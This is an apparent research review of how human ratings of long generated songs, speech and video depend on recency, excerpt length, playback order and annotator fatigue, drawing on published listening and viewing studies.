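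The order of the pieces had a clearer effect. People who heard the recital in order of increasing intensity rated its overall intensity 66.8 out of 100 on average, and people who heard the same pieces in the opposite order rated it 57.6. The gap was nearly the same in the second experiment, which used two different pieces (73.0 and 63.8), although that result is significant only in a one-sided test. The design can't show whether listeners responded to the rising trend or just to the strong finish.

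The listeners also seemed to rate the recital by averaging their ratings of the six pieces rather than thinking back to individual moments. If people treat the parts of a long podcast or video the same way, a short bad segment could count as much as a long good one. The experiment may have encouraged this averaging, though, because listeners had to give a rating after every piece.

None of these studies shows that peaks and endings predict how much people like a song. Listeners tended to like pieces they remembered as intense (the correlation was 0.66 in Rozin and colleagues' experiment and 0.63 in Schäfer and colleagues'), but more than half of the variation in liking remained unexplained. Schäfer and colleagues warn that pleasantness might depend much more on the beginning than intensity does, because people decide within seconds whether they like a piece, as Belfi and colleagues also found.

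The closest evidence on preferences between whole works comes from advertising. Rozin and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Baumgartner, Sujan and Padgett in which viewers preferred commercials that had high emotional peaks, became more positive as they went on and ended well. Commercials are short and meant to leave a good memory, but they are creative works rather than damaged pictures.

Judgments of musical quality can also depend more on the opening than on a later passage. Waddell, Perkins and Williamon (2018), in *Making an impression*, inserted performance errors into recordings of piano pieces and had 42 musicians rate the performances. An error in the opening lowered both the early ratings and the final rating. When the same error came in the recapitulation, where the opening material returns, the ratings dipped temporarily but the final rating did not change significantly.

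This is nearly the opposite of what Aldridge found for television. One reason may be that the musicians rated continuously, a method that removed the recency effect in Hands and Avons' study. Another may be that the recapitulation isn't the very end, so the pianist had time to recover. The musicians may also have taken an early mistake as evidence of a poor pianist, which then affected how they heard the rest of the performance. Annotators might react the same way to a garbled first line in a generated song.

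### From picture faults to generated songs

Much of the strongest evidence for recency comes from material that differs from songs in important ways. A television viewer can treat every fault as a loss, but a quiet verse isn't a fault and may make the chorus sound powerful. The ending of a film can change what earlier scenes meant, which no weighted average of separate moments can represent. Songs also repeat themselves, so someone who hears a chorus at 0:50, 1:50 and 2:40 hasn't forgotten it by the end, whatever weight the formula gives the first minute.

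In a pairwise vote, the first song's last note is three minutes old by the time the second song ends, and a time constant of 26 seconds would leave almost nothing of it. Yet people do remember something. Most likely they form an opinion when the first song ends and remember that opinion while they hear the second. Schäfer and colleagues report that viewers in Fredrickson and Kahneman's film study gave much the same overall ratings after a short delay as after a longer one, which gives this explanation some support.

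The implications for generated outputs are therefore inferred. Suppose song A gets worse towards the end, with an impairment of 1 for two and a half minutes and 4 for the last 30 seconds, while song B has an impairment of 2 throughout. A's average is 1.5, so someone who averaged every moment would choose A. The television formula gives A an overall impairment of 3.5, so someone who judged that way would choose B. An annotator who stopped both songs before 2:30 would choose A without having heard it get worse.

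The same pair can produce opposite labels, depending on how much of each song the annotators play and how they combine what they hear. The studies of music suggest that the average matters more for songs than for damaged pictures, so the penalty for a bad ending is probably smaller than in this example. It could still reverse a close vote. If a team compares annotators who stop early with those who listen to the whole song, the two groups will probably disagree most about songs like A.

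The best label for a developer to collect may depend on how people will use the output. Rozin and colleagues point out that people decide whether to repeat or recommend an experience from their memory of it. So a company that hopes listeners will come back to a song has good reason to train on retrospective votes, even if a bad ending lowers those votes more than its length would justify. People hardly form a memory of background music, so the quality of an ordinary minute may matter more there.

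A strong chorus should help a song by more than its share of the running time, because it sets the peak. One peak may be enough, since Schäfer and colleagues found that the number of peaks in a song had almost no relation to its remembered intensity (a correlation of 0.12). But the average also counts heavily, so a great chorus probably won't make up for dull verses. Developers who train on whole-song votes might therefore get generators that produce one impressive passage per song, with less pressure to improve the rest than listeners would want.

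Ending on the chorus would combine a peak with a strong finish, but a quiet outro isn't necessarily a mistake. Rozin and colleagues found that moments mattered more when they were more intense than the moment just before, and that passages of falling intensity had little effect. A gradual fade-out may therefore harm a song less than its position at the end would suggest, while a sudden glitch in the last few seconds could harm it a great deal.

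Duration neglect would mean that annotators give a longer song little credit for containing more good music. If one model generates 90-second songs and another sustains the same quality for three minutes, annotators may rate them about equally, although sustaining quality for longer is harder. Researchers who care about sustained quality would have to ask about it directly or compare songs of equal length.

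Researchers could test much of this guesswork by inserting the same few seconds of garbled singing near the start, in the middle or near the end of good generated songs. Annotators would play each version in full and compare it with the same rival song. If late damage loses more votes than early damage, the recency effect found for television also applies to songs. If early damage loses more, first impressions matter more, as they did for the musicians who judged piano performances. Doubling the length of the garbled passage in some versions would also test duration neglect.

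## Can ratings of short excerpts stand in for the whole?

A three-minute song can be split into eighteen ten-second excerpts. If a listener's rating of the song were the average of their ratings of the excerpts, researchers could estimate it by playing two or three excerpts chosen at random. The only error would come from sampling, and playing more excerpts would reduce it.

Using excerpt ratings in place of a rating of the whole assumes that an excerpt gets the same rating on its own as it would inside the whole, and that the rating of the whole is the average of the ratings of its parts. The second assumption is doubtful, because people give extra weight to the worst moments and often to the end. If the goal is only to rank models, excerpts can score higher or lower than complete outputs, as long as the better model still comes out ahead.

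### The same news as sentences and as paragraphs

*Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech* (Clark, Silen and colleagues, 2019) tested both conditions on synthetic speech at Google. The researchers collected ratings of 103 news paragraphs, averaging three sentences each, in three ways. Annotators heard single sentences, whole paragraphs, or a sentence or two of context followed by the part they had to rate. Eight annotators rated each item from 1 to 5, with half points allowed. The researchers also ran the tests with recordings of a human reader.

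The synthetic voice used WaveNet, a neural network that generates the sound wave itself. This earlier-generation speech system produced each sentence without any information about the one before. A synthetic paragraph was therefore just its sentences played in order, so the averaging assumption had a good chance of holding.

Ratings of single sentences did not match ratings of whole paragraphs. Annotators rated the synthetic paragraphs lower than the sentences they were made of. With the human reader, they rated paragraphs slightly but significantly higher than single sentences.

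Clark and colleagues offer several explanations for the lower scores. Annotators may judge a passage by the worst thing they hear, and a longer passage has more chances to contain something bad. Longer passages also demand more concentration, which might lower ratings by itself. Or the longer passages may really have sounded worse, because the system did not adjust the intonation of one sentence to fit the next.

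The results for human recordings count against the concentration explanation, because listening to a paragraph read by a person also takes concentration, yet its rating went up. These results fit the intonation explanation best. A good reader uses intonation to connect each sentence to the one before it, and listeners can notice this only if they hear both sentences.

Paragraph ratings were also almost uncorrelated with length, whether measured in sentences (−0.020) or words (0.029). If worst moments or mental effort had lowered the ratings, long paragraphs should have scored lower than short ones. This evidence is limited because 92 of the 103 paragraphs had two to four sentences, so there were few long ones to compare.

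The sentence ratings also predicted the paragraph ratings poorly. The average rating of a paragraph's sentences had a correlation of 0.296 with the paragraph's own rating, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation. The rating of the best sentence was a slightly better predictor (0.345) and that of the worst a slightly weaker one (0.234). If the worst moment mattered most, the worst sentence should have been the better predictor, but with 103 paragraphs each correlation is uncertain by nearly 0.2 in either direction.

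Clark and colleagues then checked whether a sentence's position mattered. In three-sentence paragraphs, the rating of the first sentence helped predict the rating of the whole. They found no such pattern in paragraphs of two or four sentences.

Noise must account for some of the weakness in these correlations. Suppose ratings of the same item have a standard deviation of 0.8. The average of eight ratings then has a standard error of about 0.28, while the true scores of the paragraphs, all in one voice, may differ by only about 0.3. Under those assumptions, even a perfect relationship between sentence and paragraph scores would produce a measured correlation of about 0.64. A measured correlation of 0.296 would correspond to a true one of about 0.46, still far below what the averaging assumption requires.

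The correlations also compare paragraphs spoken by one voice. Two speech systems may differ much more than two paragraphs from the same system, so sentence ratings could be good enough to identify the better system even if they were nearly useless for finding a system's best paragraph.

### Playing the context first

The third test by Clark and colleagues is a compromise between rating isolated sentences and rating whole paragraphs. Annotators hear one sentence and then rate how appropriate the next one sounds as a continuation. They rate only a few seconds of speech, but they don't have to imagine its context.

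The results depended heavily on the context. Synthetic sentences scored higher after another synthetic sentence than alone, but the same recordings got the lowest scores in the experiment when they followed a sentence from the human reader. Clark and colleagues conclude that the context acted as an anchor, and that annotators were partly judging whether the second sentence matched the first in quality.

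They saw a milder version of this in two-person conversations. Synthetic turns scored 3.8 to 4.0 on their own and 4.3 to 4.4 after a synthetic turn by the other speaker. After a human turn, the synthetic turns scored lower than that, but no lower than they did on their own. A different person's voice seems to anchor ratings less than the same person's does.

A gain of almost half a point is large, given that the rated speech was the same. Part of the gain may be due to the question, which changed from how natural the speech was to how appropriate it was. Either way, the same excerpt can get different ratings in different settings.

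Clark and colleagues still recommend testing in context, alongside other tests, because it lets people judge how sentences fit together without having to rate whole paragraphs. But when the test is used to compare models and each model supplies its own context, a uniformly mediocre model gets credit for being consistent. Using the same context for every model avoids this, which is easy when models continue the same opening but impossible with two complete songs, because they have no passage in common.

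*Quality of Experience and HTTP Adaptive Streaming* (Garcia, De Simone and colleagues) describes a test in which viewers watch a five-minute video whose picture is damaged for 10 seconds out of every 16. During the 6 clean seconds that follow, they rate the damaged stretch. Viewers follow a continuous programme, as they would at home, but each rating covers only 10 seconds.

### Do excerpts at least rank models correctly?

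*HiGNN-TTS* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings of four Mandarin speech systems at two lengths. Twenty listeners heard 20 sentences of about 5 seconds and 10 passages of about 40 seconds from each system. The table shows the average ratings, most with a margin of error of 0.10 to 0.12.

| System | 5-second sentences | 40-second passages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiGNN-TTS | 4.09 | 3.86 | −0.23 |
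| ATCE | 3.91 | 3.44 | −0.47 |
| HCE | 3.85 | 3.46 | −0.39 |
| FS2-BERT | 3.52 | 3.34 | −0.18 |

Every system scored lower on the longer passages than on the short sentences. The best and worst systems stayed the same, and the middle two switched places, though their scores were too close to tell apart at either length. The short sentences were enough to identify the best system, but they understated its lead over the runner-up, which was 0.18 points on sentences and 0.40 on passages.

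Guo and colleagues attribute the lower scores to listener fatigue, but they didn't test this. Tired listeners would probably mark all four systems down by similar amounts, whereas the losses ranged from 0.18 to 0.47. It seems more likely that the longer passages exposed weaknesses that were worse in some systems than in others. Including human recordings at both lengths, as the Google experiment did, would have helped settle the question.

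*Long-Form Speech Generation with Spoken Language Models* (Park, Salazar and colleagues, 2025) presents models that are given ten seconds of an audiobook and generate a new continuation lasting several minutes. Annotators rated the naturalness of one five-second slice from each minute of a four-minute continuation, a total of 20 seconds, or about 8% of the output.

Rating slices worked well for detecting a decline in sound quality. TWIST-7B, an older model that had to be run in repeated short windows to reach four minutes, fell from 2.43 in the first minute to 1.84 in the last. The team's own SpeechSSM-2B scored between 4.12 and 4.16 throughout, about the same as the human readers (4.09 to 4.12).

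The stories themselves were much worse than the human ones. Park and colleagues had a language model compare transcripts of the continuations with transcripts of the real audiobooks for fluency, coherence, logic and interest, and the real audiobook won every time. In one continuation, the hero Philip stays in the story for minutes, but no plot connects his scenes, which involve a pile of beer, Prince Albert and Captain Kidd.

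The two tests ranked the team's own models differently. Slices from the larger SpeechSSM-9B scored lower (3.86 to 3.95) than those from the 2B version, but the language model chose the larger model's transcripts 75% of the time. The tests measured different things, since Park and colleagues told annotators to ignore grammar and content, and a transcript contains no voice. Someone relying on the slices alone would have picked the 2B model, whose transcripts lost most of the comparisons. We don't know which model people would have preferred after four minutes of listening.

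### Listening to complete recordings

Generated speech and some of the tests of it have since become much longer. *EMILIA2* (2026) introduces a large collection of speech recordings and two models trained on it. To test whether the models followed instructions about speaking style, annotators listened to each recording in full, though the scripts came from recordings shorter than five minutes.

Another test in the paper used scripts whose human recordings average almost 12 minutes and run up to 30. Each model generated speech from them both in one pass and as separate chunks of about 25 seconds that were then joined. Ten annotators each rated ten scripts in five versions, including the human recording. If their scripts were of average length, each annotator had about ten hours of audio to listen to.

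The table compares the AR model, which generates speech in order, with the NAR model, which generates the whole recording in parallel. Speech recognition software measures the error rate, by character for Chinese and by word for English.

| Model and language | Errors, chunks | Errors, one pass | Naturalness, chunks | Naturalness, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR, Chinese | 4.36% | 3.67% | 3.30 | 4.05 |
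| AR, English | 2.44% | 6.82% | 4.08 | 4.10 |
| NAR, Chinese | 1.73% | 8.62% | 3.90 | 4.05 |
| NAR, English | 1.52% | 6.62% | 4.00 | 4.10 |

Recordings assembled from chunks had fewer errors in three of the four cases, but those made in one pass sounded more natural in all four. *EMILIA2* attributes this to the joins, where intonation and conversational rhythm restart.

Only the first difference in naturalness, for AR in Chinese, is clearly larger than the margins of error, and in that case the chunks also had more errors. So the test doesn't firmly establish that joined chunks can be more accurate yet sound worse. But cutting NAR's Chinese errors to a fifth brought no gain in naturalness, which shows that accuracy over short stretches is a poor guide to the whole.

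An excerpt test would probably have favored the chunks even more. A ten-second excerpt cut at random from joined 25-second chunks contains a join only about 40% of the time. When it does, the listener hears one slightly odd transition and can't tell that it recurs every 25 seconds for 12 minutes.

These results also show why it matters whether researchers cut a short clip from a long output or have the model generate only a short one. This made no difference for the WaveNet voice, which always worked one sentence at a time, but it makes a large difference for NAR. NAR's error rate in Chinese was 1.00% on a standard set of short sentences and 8.62% on the long scripts. The comparison is rough because the scripts differ, but the error rate also rose with the length of the recording within the long set. Ratings of clips generated on their own may therefore be a poor guide to the quality of any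 part of a long output, let alone the whole.

### How short can a video clip be?

Television engineers have asked how short a clip can be without reducing the quality of the ratings. Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment*, showed 24 students pairs of clips lasting 1.5, 3, 5, 7 or 10 seconds. Each pair contained an original and a compressed or blurred version of it. More critical viewers gave the two clips scores that were further apart.

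The gap grew with length up to 7 seconds, but the effect was small. Viewers were significantly less critical at 1.5 seconds than at 5, 7 or 10, and the three longer lengths did not differ significantly. When asked for the shortest length they felt confident judging, 12 of the 23 viewers in the final analysis chose 5 seconds and 8 chose 3. Nobody chose 10, the length the ITU recommends. Mercer Moss and colleagues therefore recommend 5-second clips, which would cut each comparison from 25 seconds to 15, including 5 seconds for voting.

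They limit this advice to scenes that stay much the same from beginning to end, as three of their four clips did. In the fourth, a shot of bottles and cans, the camera stopped moving after 7 seconds and some text on the screen stood still. Viewers were much more critical of the 10-second version, probably because damage is easier to see on text that doesn't move. Ratings of a 7-second excerpt didn't show this at all, even though the excerpt covered 70% of the clip.

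Lengthening a clip well beyond 10 seconds can have the opposite effect, raising its ratings. *QoE in 10 seconds* (Fröhlich, Egger and colleagues, 2012) compared ratings of videos lasting 10, 15 or 30 seconds with those of videos lasting one, two or four minutes. According to a summary by Mercer Moss and colleagues, viewers rated the longer group significantly higher, but length made no significant difference within either group. The suggested reason is that people who watch for minutes become absorbed in the content and pay less attention to compression faults. The effect was strongest for the least compressed videos.

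Longer viewing raised the ratings of compressed television, but longer listening lowered the ratings of synthetic speech. This is probably because the story in a professional programme distracts viewers from a slightly blurred picture, whereas the extra sentences of synthetic speech gave listeners more evidence that the system didn't understand what it was reading. Longer viewing could raise or lower the ratings of a generated video, depending on whether its story stays coherent, so no fixed correction can turn excerpt ratings into ratings of the whole.

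### From one minute to six

In *Cumulative Quality Modeling for HTTP Adaptive Streaming*, Tran, Pham Ngoc and colleagues (2019) measured how a video's rating changes as people see more of it. They simulated streaming six videos, including films, a talk show and a football match, twice each over an unsteady mobile connection, so the picture quality kept changing. From each six-minute session they made six test clips, which all started at the beginning and lasted from one to six minutes, in one-minute steps.

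This produced 72 test videos. Seventy-one people took part, each video received 23 valid ratings, and the experiment took about 160 hours. Average ratings ranged from about 2 to 4.7. Tran and colleagues trace one session minute by minute. Its rating fluctuated strongly as later minutes were added, so a rating of the first minute would have been a poor substitute for a rating of all six.

They also built a formula that predicts the rating from the quality of shorter stretches:

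rating = 0.280 × last 50 seconds + 0.426 × average stretch + 0.280 × worst 50 seconds + 0.014 × best 50 seconds

The average has the largest weight in the formula, but it accounts for less than half of the prediction. The best stretch hardly matters, and Tran and colleagues found no significant effect of the first stretch. Suppose a six-minute video has a quality of 4 throughout, except for 50 seconds at 2. The plain average is about 3.7, but the formula gives about 3.3 if the bad stretch comes in the middle and 2.8 if it comes at the end. An excerpt that missed the bad stretch would score 4.

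The formula's predictions correlated at 0.93 with people's ratings of videos that Tran and colleagues had not used to fit it. Older formulas, most designed for shorter sessions, also did well on one-minute videos but became less accurate as the videos got longer. The least accurate, based on sessions of 5 to 15 seconds, had a correlation of 0.63 over all lengths.

In *Subjective Analysis and Objective Characterization of Adaptive Bitrate Videos*, Søgaard, Tavakoli and colleagues (2016) also derived a relationship between ratings of six-minute videos containing a series of quality changes and earlier ratings of the individual changes.

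The picture quality of a video's parts can predict the quality of the whole if researchers measure every part and give extra weight to the worst and the last. Two or three random excerpts aren't enough, because they will usually miss both of those parts.

These formulas also address an easier problem than a formula for generated songs or films would. Every video in the streaming experiments came from a finished programme, so the plot made sense and the actors' faces stayed consistent. Only the technical quality varied, and viewers can rate that at any moment.

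### What an excerpt can't contain

Excerpts work best for faults that are present most of the time. Ten seconds are usually enough to hear hiss, a metallic voice or slurred consonants, or to see a blurred picture and limbs that bend the wrong way. Rare faults are harder to catch. If a three-minute song has a single one-second glitch, a random ten-second excerpt has only about a 6% chance of including any of it.

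Gradual changes may be unnoticeable in any single excerpt but obvious when two distant excerpts are played back to back. A singer's voice can slowly turn into someone else's, and a character can return to a scene with a different face. *EMILIA2* reports an automatic version of this check, which measured how closely the voice matched a sample of the intended speaker. Between the first minute and the tenth, the similarity score fell by 0.017 for the NAR model and rose by 0.004 for human recordings. The model's drop is tiny, but an annotator could check for larger ones by playing excerpts from 0:10 and 2:40 in succession, which takes 20 seconds.

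Other qualities can only be judged from the whole piece, such as a song's structure or whether an ending resolves a film's plot. Short excerpts reveal some kinds of repetition but not others. Some of the older models that Park and colleagues tested got stuck on a phrase and repeated it dozens of times, which anyone would notice in five seconds. But a song that uses the same verse melody six times sounds fine in every excerpt.

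The same prompt might produce two ballads. Song A has a clear, expressive voice and a good melody, but it repeats that melody for three minutes without reaching a chorus. Song B has a slightly muffled voice, but its quiet verses build to a chorus, and the last chorus adds a harmony. Annotators comparing ten-second excerpts would probably choose A nearly every time, but those who hear both songs in full may well choose B.

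If the models in a study differ mainly in their voices, excerpts will probably rank them correctly and save a lot of time. As sound quality improves and models become harder to tell apart in ten seconds, more of the remaining differences will probably be like the one between A and B. A team can check whether excerpts work for its models by having annotators also judge a sample of pairs in full. For 100 pairs of three-minute songs, with three annotators per pair, this takes 30 hours of listening. If the full-length votes favor a different model than the excerpt votes do, the excerpts are measuring something other than the quality of whole songs.

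## Does it matter which output is played first?

An annotator judges the second of two songs against a memory of the first, so the songs are judged under different conditions even if both play in full. Order bias is a change in the vote caused by which output plays first or which appears on the left of the screen.

Playback order and screen position tend to go together, because people probably start with the left or top player. Playback order changes what annotators remember, whereas screen position can change which button they press when they are unsure or inattentive, even if they are comparing images. Researchers can separate the two effects by randomizing which output appears on the left and, independently, which one plays first. If votes still favor the left, the cause is screen position.

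Visitors to Music Arena can play either track first. The labels A and B refer to the tracks' positions on the page, so only the playback log shows which track a visitor heard first.

### Voters play the first track for longer

In slides for NeurIPS 2025, Kim and colleagues report that the median listening time for the first track on Music Arena was three times that for the second. They don't give the times in seconds or compare how often the first and second tracks won.

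Visitors may play the first track for longer because it takes longer to judge. They have just typed a prompt and don't yet know what a good response to it sounds like. When they start the second track, they can compare it with the first, and a few seconds may be enough to tell which is better. They may also be impatient and play the second track only until the voting buttons unlock. Some may enjoy the first track and let it run, since they came to the site for free music.

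None of these explanations implies that the votes favor one track. A visitor may stop the second track after five seconds because it's obviously worse or obviously better. If both happen equally often, the votes will split evenly despite the threefold gap. To find a bias, someone would have to count how often the track played first wins. Kim and colleagues plan to release data monthly, including the playback logs, so outside researchers could do this.

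The gap could also help some models at the expense of others, even if neither position has an advantage overall. Visitors who play only a few seconds of the second track judge it by its opening, so a song with a long, quiet introduction is at a greater disadvantage when it comes second. Putting every model second equally often doesn't solve this, because a model whose songs tend to start slowly will still lose votes in half of its comparisons.

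A later analysis of the released data hints at a bias towards one slot. *APEX* (Husain and Herremans, 2026) tested whether predicted popularity and aesthetic scores could predict votes on Music Arena. Of the 1,259 votes it kept, all with a clear winner, track A won 674 (53.5%) and track B won 585. Fair coin tosses would produce a gap at least this large only about 1% of the time.

Husain and Herremans treat this as an imbalance to correct when training their classifiers, not as a finding about voters. It would be evidence of a position effect if the site assigns models to the two slots at random. Otherwise, stronger models may have been placed in slot A more often. It also doesn't show that the track played first has an advantage, since some visitors may have started with B.

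### Measured order effects

In 1860 the German psychologist Gustav Fechner described the time-order error, in which people who compare two equal things one after the other judge them to be unequal. In *Time-Order Effects for Aesthetic Preference*, Hellström describes a 1967 study in which Koh looked for this error in music. Koh paired excerpts that other listeners had rated equally pleasant and left about six seconds between them. The vocal excerpts lasted 60 seconds and the piano excerpts 15. Listeners tended to prefer the second of two pleasant excerpts and the first of two unpleasant ones. On average, they slightly preferred the second.

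Hellström's explanation is that people fill gaps in their memory with a general impression of what such things are like. The first excerpt then seems more ordinary than it did while it was playing. In a formula, with q for the quality of each excerpt, r for the listener's reference level and w for the weight of what they actually heard:

perceived difference = [w₁q₁ + (1 − w₁)r] − [w₂q₂ + (1 − w₂)r]

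For example, let r be 0, w₁ be 0.7 and w₂ be 0.9. Two equally good songs with a quality of 2 count as 1.4 and 1.8, so the second wins. Two equally bad songs with a quality of −2 count as −1.4 and −1.8, so the first wins.

Hellström tested the idea on 30 people with seven-note jingles lasting 1.4 seconds. The second jingle's quality influenced their choices significantly more than the first's, and its influence grew as the silence between the jingles lengthened from half a second to four seconds. The overall preference for the second jingle was too small to distinguish from chance. If delay weakens the first item's influence, a three-minute song in between should weaken it more, but results from four seconds of silence may not predict the effect of three minutes of music.

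*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) measured order effects in a test much closer to current practice. Forty-six listeners each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies read aloud by a text-to-speech system. They had to play both replies in full before they could skip or replay anything, and the researchers balanced the order. On a scale from 1 to 100, listeners rated the second reply an average of 2.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 4.7).

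People who read the same replies one after the other showed about the same shift. Broukhim and colleagues therefore attribute it to sequential presentation in general, not to sound. They call the bias strong, but it's small compared with the differences between replies. When listeners picked a winner, the median gap between their two ratings was 20 points. Even when they declared a tie, the ratings differed by 3.9 points on average. A shift of 2.6 points would rarely reverse a clear preference, although it could change the result of a close one.

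These replies were also shorter than most songs. A trial, including the ratings, took 136 seconds on average, so the average reply can't have lasted much more than a minute.

Some human tests find no order effect. *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) reports that people chose the answer in slot A in 49.8% of 456 votes and the one in slot B in 50.2%. But these people were comparing written answers about videos, with the differences highlighted, and could reread both. Most pairs also had a clear winner, with 93% of votes going to the answer the researchers intended to be better, so order had little room to matter. With 456 votes, the margin of error is about 4.6 percentage points, so the test could have missed a small bias.

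Screen position may have the opposite effect from order in time. *Beware how you compare* (Englund and Hellström, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which people compared items shown side by side, such as apples and pears. They tended to prefer the left item when both were attractive and the right item when both were unattractive. Englund and Hellström attribute such effects to the direction in which people make the comparison.

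If annotators play the left song first, a good song on the left may benefit from its position on the screen but suffer from being heard first. The two effects could partly cancel, in which case a simple count of left and right votes would understate both.

### Adding order to the Bradley–Terry model

One extra term, g, lets the Bradley–Terry model account for order:

P(A wins when first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + g)))

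A positive g favors the output that plays first, and a negative g favors the one that plays second. When A plays second, the formula subtracts g instead of adding it. If the two models are equally good and g is 0.2, the first output wins 55% of the votes.

Many leaderboards express scores in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. One unit of s is about 174 Elo points, so a g of 0.2 equals about 35 points. If a team always plays model A first, A will appear 35 points better than an equally good rival. If slot A's lead in the votes that Husain and Herremans used came entirely from position, it would correspond to a g of about 0.14, or 25 Elo points.

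Playing each model first in half of the comparisons removes the average bias. Equal models win 55% of the votes when played first and 45% when played second, which averages 50%. If model A's true lead is 0.5, it wins about 67% of the time when played first and 57% when played second. The average is 62%, the same as without an order effect.

The individual labels still contain the error. In this last example, reversing the order of 100 pairs would change at least nine labels, with no way to tell which ones. These errors do little harm to a ranking, which averages over many votes. They matter more when a developer trains a reward model, because each wrong label trains the network to score the worse song higher. If the developer recorded the order, the training formula can include g, so that the network doesn't have to learn the order effect as a feature of the music.

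Researchers can use the order term to adjust a large set of binary votes for playback order, as long as someone recorded which output played first. They can't adjust a single binary vote afterwards, which is partly why Broukhim and colleagues recommend ratings on a continuous scale.

A single g is still a simplification. If Hellström is right, playing order gives an advantage to the first of two bad songs and the second of two good ones. In a mixed collection, these effects could cancel, so the estimated g could be close to zero even though order affected many votes. Researchers could check for this by estimating g separately for weak and strong pairs. Balancing the order for every pair of models protects the ranking whether or not the effect varies this way.

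When playback order is balanced, the label for each vote also has to identify which output won, not just its position. If the label "A" means "the output that played first", two annotators who prefer the same song but hear it in opposite orders will appear to disagree. Broukhim and colleagues calculated a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.01 for audio votes coded by position, and they attribute this to the balanced order.

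### Remedies and their costs

Tossing a coin before each comparison is the easiest way to vary the order, but it doesn't guarantee an even split. If A plays first in 60 of 100 comparisons, a fifth of the bias remains, which is about 7 Elo points with a g of 0.2. A controlled study can avoid this by using a fixed schedule in which each output plays first equally often. An open website can randomize which output appears in each slot, but visitors can play them in any order unless the site locks the second player until the first has run.

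Free switching lets annotators refresh their memory of either song. On Artificial Analysis' *Music Arena Leaderboard*, voters see a player on each side and can press one key to toggle between them and another to restart. Toggling shortens the delay between the passages they compare, which helps them judge voice and sound quality more than structure. Voters still hear one song first and one last, and researchers can check whether that order mattered only if the log records every switch.

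Two videos can play side by side at the same time, so neither comes first and playback takes half as long. But viewers can look closely at only one video at a time, and may miss a face changing on the left while they watch the right. Position bias also remains, so the sides still need balancing. Sound is a further problem because two soundtracks playing together are unintelligible. Muting both hides the speech and music, and playing only one soundtrack gives that video an advantage. Viewers could watch the pair twice, hearing a different soundtrack each time, but that takes as long as watching the videos one after the other.

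Replaying the first output takes less time than starting again, but it may shift the bias instead of removing it. An annotator who hears song A, song B and then A again has heard A twice and most recently, and the comparison takes nine minutes instead of six. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, listeners chose to replay the first clip after hearing the second in 23% of trials, and the second clip still had an advantage on average.

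A team can also have the same annotator judge a pair again in reverse order. If the annotator chooses the same song both times, order probably didn't decide the vote. If the choice changes, order may be the cause, or the songs may be equally good and the annotator may be guessing. Suppose the songs are equal, g is 0.2 and the two votes are independent. The annotator will choose the same song twice about 50% of the time, whichever song plays first 30% of the time, and whichever plays second 20% of the time. With no order effect, the last two figures would both be 25%. The bias appears only in the difference between them, so measuring it takes many repeated pairs.

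Playing two three-minute songs again in reverse order brings the total to twelve minutes, and the annotator may remember the earlier vote and stick to it. Giving the reversed pair to a different annotator avoids this, but then a difference in taste can look like an order effect. Reversal is much easier with automatic judges, which don't get tired. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) averages the results from both orders in its tests of AI models that judge speech.

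Another option is to exclude annotators who favor one side. *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that turn a short request into detailed instructions for a video generator. Sixty experts judged about 80 pairs each, including pairs of the resulting videos, with left and right positions randomized for each pair. Before fitting the Bradley–Terry model, the researchers tested each expert for a significant preference for one side and discarded all judgments from those who had one.

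Testing whether each expert favors one side catches people who press the same button without paying attention, but it mostly misses mild biases. With 80 votes and the usual 5% threshold, an expert fails only by choosing the same side at least 50 times. Someone who tends to pick the left output 55% of the time would fail only about one time in nine. Among 60 experts with no bias at all, about two would fail by chance.

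Exclusion also can't correct an order effect that most annotators share, such as a better memory of the second song. When outputs are long, it also discards a lot of listening time. Eighty pairs of three-minute songs take eight hours to play in full, so excluding one annotator discards a full working day.

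## Do judgements get worse during a long session?

An annotator who compares eighty pairs of three-minute songs listens for eight hours, and the votes from the last hour may be less reliable than those from the first. Researchers often call this fatigue, a word that covers three different problems. An annotator's mind may wander partway through a long output, even if it's the first one of the day. Their judgment may get worse over the session as they tire. Or they may judge as carefully as before but use the rating scale differently, such as more strictly.

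Annotators who lose attention may guess. Suppose the better of two models wins 70% of attentive votes, but a fifth of all votes are random guesses. Its win rate falls to 66%, and its lead on the Bradley–Terry scale shrinks by 22%. Agreement between annotators falls further, because if either one guesses, their votes can match only by chance. Both pay attention in only 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8), so a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.5 drops to 0.32.

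A lapse in attention doesn't always produce a random vote. An annotator who misses a change of voice at 2:10 can still vote confidently on the rest of the song. If a dull second verse makes several annotators stop paying attention at the same point, they will all miss the change, and their labels will agree.

If annotators get worse as they tire, they should guess more often towards the end of the session. They will probably also spend less time listening, but that alone doesn't prove fatigue, because people also get faster with practice.

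When annotators change how they use the scale during a session, the average rating rises or falls, or the ratings bunch in the middle. If people stop using 1 and 5 on a five-point scale, the gap between two models shrinks even though their order stays the same. Pairwise votes mostly avoid this problem because an annotator who has become stricter is stricter about both songs, although that annotator may press a "both are bad" button more often.

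### Recommended session lengths

ITU's *Methodology for the subjective assessment of the quality of television pictures* (2012) limits a session to about half an hour, but the clause that sets this limit cites no experiment to support it. Testers discard the first five or so ratings of the first session, and about three at the start of each later one, because viewers are still settling into the task. They should also balance the order of the material so that tiredness affects all test conditions equally. ITU approved the current edition in 2023.

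In half an hour, a rater can make about 60 of the standard's half-minute judgments but only five comparisons of three-minute songs. A team that followed the advice on practice ratings literally would spend the whole first session on practice.

Online tests are usually much shorter. ITU's current standard for speech is P.808, *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021). A companion report, ITU's *Subjective evaluation of media quality using a crowdsourcing approach* (2018), recommends tasks of no more than a couple of minutes and at most 20 speech clips per test. Short tasks leave less time for people to get exhausted or lose their internet connection. The report also recommends that annotators repeat their training, ideally within an hour, although it allows up to 24 hours for speech.

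Even one pair of three-minute songs exceeds the two-minute limit. A session can easily stay within the limit of 20 clips, but listening to 20 three-minute songs would take an hour.

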